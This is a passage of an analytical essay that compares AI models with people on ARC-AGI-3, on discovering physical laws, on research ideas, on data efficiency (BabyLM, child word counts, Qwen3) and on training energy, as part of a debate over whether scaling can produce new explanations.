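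In March 2026 every leading model scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43%, the higher of the two models' scores. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July and completed five public games that no model had beaten. The table combines these scores with figures from ARC Prize's *Results*. Its November figures for the standard setup are the ones Mowshowitz quoted that month.

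| Date (2026) | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Leading models | below 1% | – |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | – |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.7% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The two setups differ mainly in what the model can remember. In the standard setup, ARC Prize runs every company's model through the same simple interface. OpenAI complained in July that this interface discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, and it lost the oldest moves once the record became long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the model's score on the public games rose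 from 13.3% to 38.3%. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports ARC Prize's response that its official scores leave out company-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. ARC Prize now publishes results for both setups.

The adapted setup seems the better comparison with people, because people remember their plans from one action to the next. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% in that setup even with its reasoning effort set to "none", so memory mattered much more than how long the model thought. But memory doesn't explain the whole rise, since scores in the standard setup also rose from below 1% to 62.7% in about six months.

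In its notes, GPT-6 Astra invented a compact shorthand for each game to record where objects were, what each control did and which moves to make in what order. When ARC Prize also let it write code, it built tools for each game. In a maze with guards, for example, it started with a route-finding program, added rules for combat, then modelled the moving patrols and used another program to compare its predictions with what happened. This is a clear case of a model building a theory of an unfamiliar system and correcting it. In the adapted setup, it needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of the levels.

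ARC Prize had expected AI to remain less efficient than people, needing many more moves even when it solved a game, and says it was wrong. It still doesn't call GPT-6 Astra an AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and people designed them from concepts that everybody already has. A player who discovers that touching a red block opens a door has explained something without needing a new concept. Companies may also have trained their models on similar games. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper suggests this happened with the earlier ARC puzzles, because a Gemini model used the puzzles' numbering of the colours without being told it.

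Coloured grids are also much easier to see than the physical world. *Import AI 476* (Clark, 2026) describes a test that uses photographs and videos of ordinary scenes, with questions such as whether a bookcase has room for more books or whether a plough's chains are taking the strain. People scored 93.1% and GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6%. The two most common mistakes, missing an important detail and misidentifying something in the scene, together accounted for 41% of failures. Much of the gap may therefore come from errors in perception rather than a poor grasp of how things work.

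### Noticing that something is odd

Players of ARC-AGI-3 get no instructions, but finishing a level shows them that they have understood something. Scientists studying nature don't get that signal. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed it in *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* They put models in a simulated room of balls and boxes where one law of physics was different, told them only to explore, and checked whether they discovered the change.

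GPT-6 Astra found the altered law and ran enough experiments to support it in 16.7% of its attempts. None of the other 11 models ever did both. One of them, Claude Opus 5, also described the law correctly in 16.7% of its attempts, but never with adequate evidence.

In one room, a hidden force drove a red ball north, and pushing or throwing any object paused that force for a while. GPT-6 Astra noticed the ball start moving by itself, postponed its planned collision test, and kept measuring the delay until it worked out the rule. Gemini 3.7 Flash saw a similar restart but carried on with its planned tests.

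In another room, when a red ball and a blue ball collided, the red one turned blue and the blue one turned red. They changed back on the next collision. The balls might have been exchanging colours, or each might have been flipping between red and blue whenever something hit it. Both guesses fitted everything GPT-6 Astra had seen. It then collided two red balls. If the second guess were right, both should have turned blue, but they stayed red, so it rejected that guess. This was a test designed to refute a conjecture, of the kind Popper described, and it shows that a language model can sometimes devise one without anyone giving it a research question.

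Such successes are rare, and failing to notice anomalies can't be the main reason. When Yang and colleagues told GPT-6 Astra to look for a changed law and gave it a clue, its success rate rose only to 28.6%. Most of its reports were well supported but incomplete. In a room where red balls attracted each other, for example, it established the attraction but didn't find out how the force depended on distance. It also tended to stop early, using about 40 turns whether it was allowed 100 or 500, and it did no better with the higher limit.

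The marking was strict, since a report had to identify the conditions and any constants the model could have measured. The main comparison also had no human players, so we don't know how far 16.7% is below what a curious person would achieve. Giving physics students the same room would be a useful next step. If models learned to keep investigating until they had ruled out the alternatives, in worlds unlike any they had trained on, Deutsch's claim that they can't find problems for themselves would be much harder to defend.

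### Calculations and research ideas

Results from actual research show the same contrast between answering a question and completing an investigation. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., October 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra got the right final answer to 49 of 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. Some of the model's answers looked wrong at first, but the researchers found that the mistakes were in the human solutions.

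The result is very impressive because these were research calculations that the model could not have found in its training data. But each problem came with a theory and a definite question, and the grading covered only the final answer. The task was like deriving Kepler's ellipses from Newton's law, rather than guessing that such a law exists. A model could score 50 out of 50 without showing that it could propose a theory, and Deutsch has no reason to deny that it can calculate.

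In *PHYRD*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) went slightly further by changing the assumptions behind published physics and asking models to work out what would follow. Without access to outside sources, five models solved between 19% and 74% of these problems. Grading each step showed that they still made conceptual errors and left out parts of the argument, which a check of the final answer could miss. The best score is good evidence against the idea that models can only repeat derivations they have seen, although people still chose which assumptions to change.

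Designing experiments is closer to what Deutsch has in mind. Clark reports on TasteVal, a test in which models plan a series of machine-learning experiments and draw conclusions from the results. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, beat a baseline set by 24 experts by a margin equivalent to having 2.3 times as much compute, though the uncertainty range is wide (1.15 to 4.37 times). The test sets the research problem in advance, so it measures only part of what researchers call taste.

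Results were less impressive when Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, published in November 2026, reported that no model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. In the research tasks, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people. This fits the findings that GPT-6 Astra tended to end its explorations early and that some agents ignored evidence. An organisation judging work like its own is less objective than a proof checker, but it can consider whether an argument is interesting, which TheoPhysEval could not.

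In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Chenglei Si and colleagues tested the quality of new ideas more directly, with more than 100 researchers in natural language processing. Some wrote research proposals, and others rated those proposals and a language model's without knowing which were which. The reviewers rated the model's ideas as more novel than the experts' and perhaps slightly less feasible. Only around 200 of the roughly 4,000 ideas the model generated on a topic were distinct.

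In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), Si and colleagues randomly assigned the ideas to 43 researchers, who each spent more than 100 hours carrying one out and writing a short paper about it. Other experts then reviewed the results, again without knowing where the ideas came from. Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on every measure, including novelty. The model's earlier lead disappeared, and on many measures the human ideas now scored higher.

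Reviewers who read a proposal can judge only how good it sounds, while carrying it out tests whether the idea works. The second study is therefore much better evidence about explanation than the first. Its ideas came from a 2024 model, however, and it compared only averages. Science depends heavily on rare, excellent ideas, and 43 projects are too few to show whether people or models have more of them. A repeat with current models would be expensive but quite informative. If the models' ideas kept their scores after people had tried them, defenders of scaling could say that models have learned which ideas work as well as which ones sound new.

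### General relativity from what was known in 1911

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a harder test. As The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026, he would train a model only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, which Albert Einstein completed in 1915.

The date is well chosen, because most of the ingredients existed by then. Einstein had published special relativity in 1905. Two years later he realised that someone in a closed box can't tell whether gravity is pulling them down or the box is accelerating upwards. Mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces, and astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit was turning by about 43 seconds of arc per century more than Newton's law predicted. Physicists still lacked the idea that gravity is the curvature of space and time, and the equations to describe it.

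Mercury also shows how a model could predict well and still fail the test. In 1894 the astronomer Asaph Hall showed that changing the 2 in Newton's law to 2.00000016 would account for the extra motion. This fitted Mercury but explained nothing, and he could have chosen a slightly different number if the observations had been slightly different. Einstein's theory gives the right figure for Mercury with nothing to adjust. A system designed only to fit the known orbits would have gained little by going beyond Hall's answer.

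The test is hard to run properly. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes that telling a current model to pretend it is 1911 does not reliably remove its later knowledge, so researchers have to train a new model from scratch on old text. Even then, modern knowledge can leak in. The developers of Talkie, a model trained on English text from before 1930, avoided using modern AI to convert scanned pages to text because it can insert present-day facts. The question could also give away the answer, since asking the model whether gravity might be a kind of geometry supplies the main idea.

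Several models of this kind exist, and researchers have used them mainly to study forecasting and the psychology of people in the past. Talkie is one of the largest, with 13 billion parameters and 260 billion tokens of training text. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes TypewriterLM, which has about 7 billion parameters and whose training text ends two years before Einstein finished general relativity. The paper also compares how well such models predict text from before and after their cutoff dates, measured in bits per byte, which is similar to the bits per character that Branwen counted. Talkie averages 1.14 bits on earlier text and 1.61 on later text, so it predicts later text less well, but this comparison doesn't test whether it can discover physical laws. None of these models is known to have come close to deriving general relativity.

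This failure is very weak evidence about scaling. By the usual rule of thumb, Talkie's pretraining took about 2 × 10²² operations, roughly 150 times fewer than Kimi K2's. A bigger model would need more old text, and far less text survives from 1911 or earlier than is on the internet today. Defenders of scaling could therefore blame almost any failure on a lack of data. Researchers could reduce this problem by also testing whether the model can find ordinary results that physicists published between 1912 and 1915. If it found many of those but never came close to general relativity, a lack of basic competence would no longer be a good explanation.

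A success would be much easier to interpret. Physicists might take years to decide whether a new theory of quantum gravity was right, but they could recognise general relativity in an afternoon. The model would have to reach it without hints, and its working should show why it rejected easier fixes such as Hall's. A person would still have given it the problem, so Deutsch could say that it hadn't shown it could choose its own. But general relativity is one of the best examples of an explanation that is hard to vary. If a model trained only by text prediction and reinforcement learning found it from the books of 1911, Deutsch's claim that scaling cannot produce new explanations would be very hard to defend.

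## How much data people and models need to learn

Even on a generous estimate, Albert Einstein had heard and read fewer than a billion words by 1911. Talkie, a language model trained only on text from before 1930, learned from more than 250 times as much, and nobody has reported it coming close to deriving general relativity. Ordinary children learn to talk, reason and play new games from far less text than any capable language model has needed.

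Many critics of scaling take models' need for more data as a sign that they lack an ability people have. They argue that someone with a good explanation needs few examples, because the explanation also covers cases they haven't seen. If a network needs thousands of times as much text as a child, it may be learning from the examples without ever finding the explanation.

### Counting the words

To measure how much speech children hear, Jill Gilkerson and colleagues gave more than 300 American children small recorders to wear for whole days, and software counted the adult words around them. The organisers of BabyLM, a competition in training models on small amounts of text, used this work to put the total at 2 million to 7 million words a year, or 26 million to 91 million by age 13. The common statement that children learn language from at most about 100 million words is based on this range.

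The psychologist Michael Frank gives a wider range in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023), estimating that children hear from about 100,000 to about a million words a month. His code for the article's graph, *Figure from Frank (2024) "Bridging the Data Gap"* (mcfrank, 2024), adds 250,000 words of reading a week after age five to the upper limit. By 13, a child at that limit has heard 156 million words (13 × 12 million) and read another 104 million (8 × 52 × 250,000).

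Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens in three stages, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). The first stage used over 30 trillion tokens, the second about 5 trillion and the third hundreds of billions. If a token is about three quarters of a word, the total is about 27 trillion words.

| Estimate of a child's input by age 13 | Words | Qwen3's text as a multiple |
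|---|---|---|
| Frank's lower limit | 15.6 million | 1,700,000 |
| BabyLM's round figure | 100 million | 270,000 |
| Frank's upper limit, speech only | 156 million | 170,000 |
| Frank's upper limit, with reading | 260 million | 100,000 |

Frank estimated in 2023 that GPT-3 and Chinchilla were trained on between a thousand and a hundred thousand times as much language as people of various ages had encountered. Developers have since trained models on much more text.

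The lower limit matters because children near it also learn to talk. Alejandrina Cristia and colleagues found that Tsimane adults in the Bolivian lowlands speak very little directly to young children. But the table probably overstates how much text a model needs. Alibaba's developers used 36 trillion tokens because they had that much text and adding more kept improving the model. The text covers 119 languages and dialects, and nobody has shown that a model would need all of it to match a 13-year-old's English.

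### Models on a child's ration of text

BabyLM, a challenge that began in 2023, tests what a model can learn from a more childlike amount of language. Researchers train a model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. They can assemble their own text or use the organisers' collection, which includes conversations with children, film subtitles and children's stories. At first they could repeat the text as often as they liked. Since 2025, the total, counting repeats, may be at most ten times the word limit. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* that the rule was added because children don't hear everything dozens or hundreds of times.

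The most widely used test, BLiMP, contains 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "The dogs by the gate are barking" and "The dogs by the gate is barking". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) compares the leading entries across several years and finds that GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner, had the best scores.

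| | Words of text | Correct on BLiMP |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | – | 50% |
| GPT-BERT | 10 million | 81% |
| GPT-BERT | 100 million | 86% |
| One person's judgements | – | about 89% |
| Several people's combined judgements | – | 96% |

A larger language model had helped by writing a third of GPT-BERT's training text. Even so, the scores suggest that a network can learn most of English grammar from roughly as much language as a child hears. Charpentier and colleagues found that some of the 2025 entries did about as well on BLiMP as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, which was trained on trillions of tokens. For this skill, most of those tokens seem to have added very little.

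The small models do much worse on rarer constructions. English speakers turn "The boy who is hungry can wait" into a question by moving "can", which belongs to the main clause, to get "Can the boy who is hungry wait?" A learner who moved the first auxiliary verb instead would get "Is the boy who hungry can wait?" Most questions that children hear, such as "Is the boy hungry?", fit both rules, yet children settle on the one that depends on the structure of the sentence. Noam Chomsky argued that they must be born with constraints that favour it.

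Bazin and colleagues report that networks trained on 9.6 million words of conversation with children did not learn the structural rule. A GPT-2 model hardly did better than chance at forming questions, whether it was trained on 10 million words or 50 million. Here, as with the planets, two rules fit the evidence and the network doesn't learn the one a person would. Bazin and colleagues conclude that the results undermine the claim that language models have proved inborn grammar unnecessary, but don't show that language requires it.

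BabyLM's recent rounds have brought only modest progress. In 2025, no entry in the 100-million-word track beat the organisers' retrained version of GPT-BERT on language tasks. Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues announced a new track for English, Dutch and Chinese in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026). *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best English BLiMP score in the 2026 round by early May was 80.75%, from the 100-million-word track.

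On 8 September 2026, the leading model in the 10-million-word track came from Qiushi Engine, an AI system that carried out the research itself. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes its work and lists ten of the top entries. These entries scored 67% to 73% on BLiMP, a grammar test. They did far worse at tracking objects as someone moves them between boxes, scoring 17% to 29% on a test with five possible answers, where guessing would get about 20%. Such questions require very little vocabulary but some understanding of what is happening.

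Bazin and colleagues found no consistent sign that the models do badly because their text is poorer than what parents say to children. GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words of conversation with children scored the same on BLiMP as those trained on an equal amount of Wikipedia. Either the two kinds of text are equally useful, or children get something from conversation that these networks cannot use.

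### Through one child's eyes

Children learn words from what they hear and see, rather than from text. A child who hears "ball" while looking at a ball may also see a carpet, a dog and somebody's feet, and has to work out which of these the word refers to. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested how much of this a network could learn from one child's experience. They used 61 hours of video from a camera that the child wore on his head at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months, which captured about 1% of his waking life.

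The researchers took 600,000 frames and 37,500 transcribed remarks from the video. One network turned each frame into a list of numbers, and another did the same for each remark. Training made the two lists more alike when a frame and a remark had occurred together, and less alike when they hadn't. The researchers didn't supply the meaning of any word. In each test, they gave the networks a word and four pictures, and they counted how often the networks matched the word to the correct picture.

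The model was right 61.6% of the time on frames from the child's own world, compared with 25% for guessing. When the researchers shuffled the remarks so that they no longer matched the frames, the score fell to 26.7%, so the model had learned from words and sights occurring together. CLIP, a similar model that had learned from about 10,000 times as many examples (400 million captioned pictures), scored 66.7%, only five points higher.

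The child's model did much worse than CLIP on pictures of single objects on a white background, which it had never seen. It scored 34.7% and CLIP scored 99.4%. A toddler who knows the word "spoon" can usually recognise an unfamiliar spoon in a picture book. CLIP's extra data helped it little in the child's own surroundings but greatly improved its ability to deal with new ones, which is what matters for general intelligence.

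Vong and Lake (2025), in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning through a child's egocentric input*, repeated the study with about 500 hours of video from three children. Models trained on each child's video learned links between words and objects, so the first result wasn't peculiar to one family. It is more doubtful whether we can learn much about children from these models. According to *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* (2026), Jeffrey Bowers argues that differences between how such networks train and how children learn undermine any conclusions about the children. But the experiment does show that a simple method can find word meanings in a small sample of ordinary life without a theory of what parents are trying to say.

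### A head start from evolution

Defenders of scaling object that hundreds of millions of years of evolution shaped a baby's brain, so pretraining has to supply some of what evolution provided as well as what the child learns. Frank lists this among his possible explanations for the gap. Infants may be born with some knowledge of objects and of other people's goals, or with brain connections that lead them to acquire it quickly.

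Critics can answer that the human genome is too small to pass on much knowledge. It has about 3 billion letters, each with four possible values, so it holds at most 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. Kimi K2's trillion parameters would take up a terabyte even at one byte each, more than 1,000 times as much, and most of the genome doesn't concern the brain. Evolution therefore can't have given people anything like a pretrained model's store of facts. It could have given them a much better way of learning, since a learning algorithm can be short, but that is close to what the critics say models lack.

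Sutskever made a related point in his November 2025 interview with Patel. Evolution may explain why people are good at seeing and walking, which their ancestors did for millions of years. But algebra and programming are too recent for people to have evolved to do them, and people learn those from few examples too. He thinks this indicates that people have a better general way of learning. The argument is persuasive but not conclusive, because algebra may reuse older abilities, such as keeping track of objects and following rules.

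### Seeing and acting

The word counts also leave out everything a child sees. LeCun has estimated how much that is. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and about 2 million nerve fibres run from the two eyes to the brain. If each carries about one byte a second, the total is

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 million bytes ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes.

At about three bytes per token, Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens come to 1.1 × 10¹⁴ bytes, so by this measure the four-year-old has had slightly more data than the model. The estimate is rough. LeCun's earlier version allowed ten bytes a second for each fibre, which makes the child's total ten times larger. He uses the estimate to argue that text alone will never be enough for human-level AI.

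However, bytes are a poor measure of what someone can learn. A child who stares at a wall for an hour receives billions of bytes and learns almost nothing. People can also learn without sight. Nicholas Saunderson went blind at about the age of one, and in 1711 he took over the Cambridge professorship that Newton had held and lectured on optics. He still had touch and hearing, but they carry much less data than sight.

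Training models on images and video hasn't closed the gap so far. BabyLM's 2025 track for models that learn from images as well as text attracted one entry, which did worse than the organisers' own models. LeCun's world model V-JEPA 2 trained on over 60 times as many hours of video as a four-year-old has been awake, but its understanding is still far below a four-year-old's.

Action may matter more than sight in helping children learn. Children point at things, crawl towards them and make noises to get a response. *Why Children Learn Language Faster Than AI*, from Neuroscience News, describes a theory by Caroline Rowland and colleagues that includes this among the reasons children learn language so quickly. Technology Networks explains that such actions let children create their own chances to learn. Learners who choose what to observe can need far less data. Suppose a toy squeaks only when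 someone presses it hard enough, and the threshold could be at any of 1,000 levels. A child who chooses how hard to press can halve the range each time and find the threshold in ten presses, while someone who only watches random presses may need to see a thousand or more.

Models also choose actions during reinforcement learning and when they work as agents, so defenders can say that this advantage isn't unique to people. Critics can reply that reinforcement learning usually takes a huge number of attempts, and that people design the tasks. Children decide for themselves what they want to find out, such as why a toy squeaks.

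### Knowing more, and learning from the prompt

No 13-year-old can summarise Norwegian tax law, debug a compiler and write a sonnet in Bengali. A model that can do all three has had to read more, so a fair comparison would count only the text it needs to learn what a 13-year-old can do.

Critics can answer this by pointing to BabyLM, whose models don't have to learn tax law but still can't keep track of a key moved from a drawer to a box. Breadth doesn't seem to explain why models need so much repetition either. In experiments with invented biographies, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li (2024) found that networks stored about two bits of knowledge per parameter if they saw each fact 1,000 times during training, and about half as much if they saw it 100 times. People can often remember a surprising fact after hearing it once.

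But a trained model can also learn from very few examples in its prompt, without any change to its parameters. Developers of GPT-3 emphasised this ability, and some defenders of scaling think it should be compared with a child's learning. On this view, pretraining corresponds to evolution.

The best evidence for this view comes from the games without instructions, where GPT-6 Astra usually needed fewer moves than the human baseline when it could keep its earlier reasoning. Unless practice on similar games explains this result, the pretrained model learned these games about as efficiently as a person.

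A study of translation is harder to interpret. Kalamang is a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the internet. In 2024 Google put a grammar of the language, a word list and about 400 translated sentences in the prompt of its model Gemini 1.5 Pro. The model then translated from English into Kalamang nearly as well as a person who had studied the same material, but did less well in the other direction. Seth Aycock and colleagues separated the grammar book's parts and found that nearly all the benefit came from its translated example sentences rather than its grammatical explanations. The result therefore may not show that a model can learn a language from an explanation of how it works. The models they tested are now old, so the test is worth repeating with current ones.

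Critics have two other answers. First, a model loses what it learned from its prompt when the conversation ends, unless someone saves notes or trains the model again, so this learning doesn't build up over years as a child's does. Second, models can learn from a prompt only after training on a great deal of text. Charpentier and colleagues wanted to test BabyLM models by putting examples in the prompt, but gave up because the models couldn't reliably use them. They cite work by Catherine Olsson and colleagues on induction heads, parts of a network that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that whatever followed it will follow again. Induction heads are necessary for learning from the prompt, and they form only after 2.5 billion to 5 billion tokens of training.

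That is roughly 20 to 40 times a child's 100 million words, far less than 270,000 times. Induction heads are only a simple, early form of learning from examples, and GPT-3 was trained on about 300 billion tokens before it could learn a wide range of tasks that way. Still, the size of the gap evidently depends heavily on which ability one measures.

### Using computation to save data

For years, developers had little reason to use text efficiently because they could always collect more, but that is changing. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) note that pretraining compute grows fourfold each year, while the text on the web grows by only about 3%. They asked how good a model could be if its developers had only 200 million tokens but unlimited compute.

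A network trained on the same text too many times starts to memorise it and gets worse at predicting other text. Kim and colleagues reduced this problem by strengthening weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each step and so discourages the network from relying on details. The best setting was up to 30 times the usual one. They also trained several networks separately and averaged their predictions. They estimated that, with unlimited compute, the two changes together would need 5.17 times less data than the standard method to perform equally well. In a practical test on mathematical text, a group of networks trained repeatedly on 4 billion tokens did better than one trained in the normal way on 73 billion.

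Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, went further with only 100 million tokens, or about 75 million words. They repeatedly raised and lowered the size of the training steps, and saved a copy of the network at the end of each cycle. Each new copy also learned from the predictions of the one before it. They then combined up to 128 copies, giving more weight to those that most improved predictions on text none of them had seen. Their largest run made 960 passes through the data in total. The combined model predicted new text as well as an ordinary model trained on 12.9 times as much data, and did as well on three simple tests of knowledge as one trained on about 16 times as much.

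If a 12.9-fold gain carried over to the largest models, it would reduce their gap with a child from about 270,000-fold to 21,000-fold. Nobody knows whether it would. The model is also still weak. It correctly answered 49% of a set of easy school science questions, where guessing would get about 25%.

Mandal and colleagues say their method was inspired by Solomonoff's ideal learner, which takes a weighted average of the predictions of every possible hypothesis. Deutsch might see this as evidence that their model lacks explanatory creativity, because it uses its data better by averaging many imperfect predictors instead of finding one good explanation. But a defender of scaling won't see this as a problem if averaging keeps working.

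Another method comes a little closer to explanation. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2026), the researchers had a language model write 32 new versions of each document and trained a smaller model on these and the originals. This helped as much as having 1.48 times as much data. They then split each document into pieces and had the language model insert the reasoning that leads from one piece to the next, which raised the figure to 1.80 times. A text may therefore teach more when it includes an explanation of why it continues as it does. But part of the gain comes from the model that wrote the explanations, which had itself been trained on trillions of tokens.

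Compute can replace some data. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) gives a formula for how a developer should divide a budget between the two. Methods that use more compute in place of data have so far closed only a small part of the gap between models and people, but researchers have worked on the problem seriously for only a few years.

### Two hours of Atari

In 2015 Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind published a program, DQN, that learned to play 49 Atari games from the pictures on the screen and the score. DQN practised each game for the equivalent of about 38 days, roughly 450 times as long as the professional games tester they compared it with, who had about two hours of practice per game.

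Six years later, Weirui Ye and colleagues described EfficientZero, which learned each of 26 Atari games from two hours of play. Its median score was higher than the human tester's. It predicted the results of its actions, searched through the possibilities before choosing an action, and reused its experience many times. On these games, researchers had closed a several-hundredfold gap in practice time by improving the algorithm and using more computation per hour of play.

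The person had an advantage over the program, since people recognise ladders, keys and skulls before they touch the controls. To test how much this helps, Rachit Dubey and colleagues (2018) built a simple platform game, then changed it so that the objects no longer looked or behaved like anything familiar. People took about two minutes to finish the original and more than 20 to finish the hardest version. Much of their speed on the original came from what they already knew, which supports the defenders' point about prior learning. EfficientZero started with no such knowledge, so its two hours was in some ways a better performance than the tester's.

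But EfficientZero doesn't understand games as people do. It has to be trained from scratch on each one, and it can't explain to anyone how to get past a level. It needed only as much practice time as a person, yet it isn't generally intelligent by any of the definitions in this debate.

### Does slow learning show an inability to explain?

Judging whether a learner can explain things by how much data it needs relies on two claims, that anything that can explain will learn from few examples and that anything that needs many examples can't be explaining. Learning theory gives some support to the first claim but shows why the second is risky.

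Suppose a learner has a list of H hypotheses, one of which is correct, and discards any that contradict an example. A standard result says that

m = (ln H + ln(1/δ)) / ε

random examples are enough for it to end up, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, with a hypothesis that is wrong in no more than a fraction ε of new cases. Set both δ and ε to 0.05. A learner with 1,000 hypotheses needs about 200 examples. One that has to consider all 10³⁰¹ programs of 1,000 bits needs about 14,000.

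A good explanation reduces the data needed by removing almost everything from the list. If you know that the Earth's tilt causes the seasons, you don't need years of weather records from Australia to predict when its winter will be. But the formula doesn't depend on why the list is short. Evolution, earlier training or a designer's assumptions can also shorten it. A foal walks within hours of birth, after almost no practice, though it presumably has no theory of walking. Fast learning is therefore weak evidence that a learner has an explanation, unless we can rule out that it started with most or all of the answer.

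Slow learning is also weak evidence that a learner isn't creating explanations. Kepler relied on observations that Tycho Brahe spent decades collecting. A learner might need a great deal of experience to build its first concepts, then use them to explain new things quickly. This is roughly what defenders of scaling think happens in pretraining, and the results from the games without instructions fit their account. Critics can point to the simulated room with an altered law of physics, where GPT-6 Astra rarely found and supported the whole law, although it could have kept experimenting.

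Deutsch's argument depends less on the gap than his allies' arguments do. He thinks theories never come from data, so in his view a model that learned English from 10 million words could still be as far from AGI as one that needed 10 trillion. The gap matters more to people like Chollet, who define intelligence as efficient learning, and to Sutskever, who thinks it shows a general weakness in how models learn.

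How much data a learner needs also matters for science, because discoverers often have very little. Physicists had one small discrepancy in Mercury's orbit to explain, and no large set of similar solar systems to learn from. A machine that needed many examples of every new phenomenon would be bad at science, however many textbooks it had been trained on.

Researchers could test whether models have this problem by inventing a subject that resembles nothing in the training text, such as the chemistry of an imaginary world. They would teach it to people and models until both answered questions equally well, then change one basic rule and show them a few cases that reveal the change. A learner that understood the subject could work out which of its other beliefs had to change, while one that had only fitted the examples would need new ones for every kind of question. The researchers would count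 how many examples each learner needed before it answered as well as it had before the change, and repeat the test with models that had different amounts of pretraining.

If the number of examples a model needs to learn an unfamiliar subject fell to the human level as pretraining grew, and this held across many such subjects, the data gap would look like the result of a slower way to reach the same ability. If the number levelled off far above the human level, critics would have good evidence that more text was not supplying what people have. Training a model on 100 million words, with no help from a larger model, could settle part of the question more directly. Frank's example of ordinary human ability is a child who learns the rules of a new board game at school. If the model could do that too, then models would have needed a better way to learn rather than trillions of extra words.

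## How much energy and computation people and models use

Critics of scaling often make a similar comparison with energy. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, less than many laptops use when they are working hard. Over 20 years it uses

20 watts × 20 years × 8,766 hours a year ≈ 3.5 million watt-hours,

or 3.5 megawatt-hours (MWh). Meta reports that its 2024 model Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million GPU-hours to train, where a GPU-hour is one specialised chip working for an hour. Each chip has a rated power of 700 watts, so at full power the total is about 21.6 gigawatt-hours (GWh), or 6,200 times as much as the brain.

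The ratio is much larger for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that its training took 246 million GPU-hours and 310 GWh, about 88,000 times the energy a brain uses in 20 years. To get the energy figure, Epoch AI multiplied the chips' rated power by 2.03 to include the other hardware and by 1.2 for cooling and power conversion, then took three quarters of the result because chips seldom draw their full rated power. The same adjustments would raise the figure for Llama to about 39 GWh. Epoch AI warns that xAI's public statements about the training are vague, so the number of GPU-hours is quite uncertain. The developers of the strongest 2026 models haven't published enough for a comparable estimate. Those models' totals are probably higher, since Epoch AI reports that the compute for leading training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

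### What to count

A brain can't learn anything without a body. Someone who eats 2,000 kilocalories a day runs on about 97 watts, or 17 MWh over 20 years. People also use energy for heating, transport and everything they buy. By Epoch AI's figures, the United States uses 94 × 10¹⁵ BTU a year for 340 million people, or 81 MWh per person per year.

| What we count for the person | Energy by age 20 | Grok 4's training as a multiple |
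|---|---|---|
| Brain | 3.5 MWh | 88,000 |
| Food for the whole body | 17 MWh | 18,000 |
| An average American's share of national energy use | 1,600 MWh | 190 |

The last row understates Grok 4's energy use relative to the American total, because that total includes the fuel that power stations burn, while the 310 GWh includes only electricity. Counting the gas burned to generate that electricity would at least double the multiple.

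Sam Altman made the whole-body comparison at an event in New Delhi on 20 February 2026 (*Altman’s AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak*, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East). He said that "it also takes a lot of energy to train a human" (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI’s massive electricity usage*). He complained that people compare the energy used to train a model with the energy a person uses "to do one inference query", meaning to answer one question (*Sam Altman defends AI energy use, compares ChatGPT efficiency to humans*, The Mainstream). He said a person first needs about 20 years of food, and also depends on the evolution of the 100 billion people who have ever lived.

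Altman is right that we should compare training with training and answering with answering. But 20 years of food is 17 MWh, so a single person still learns with far less energy than a single model. Including the energy our ancestors used doesn't clearly help his case, because models learn from what those people discovered and wrote down, so that energy counts toward the model's total too. Some critics also disliked treating the energy a child consumes as energy used for training. Parents don't raise children to get questions answered, and the children would need to eat whether or not anyone built AI.

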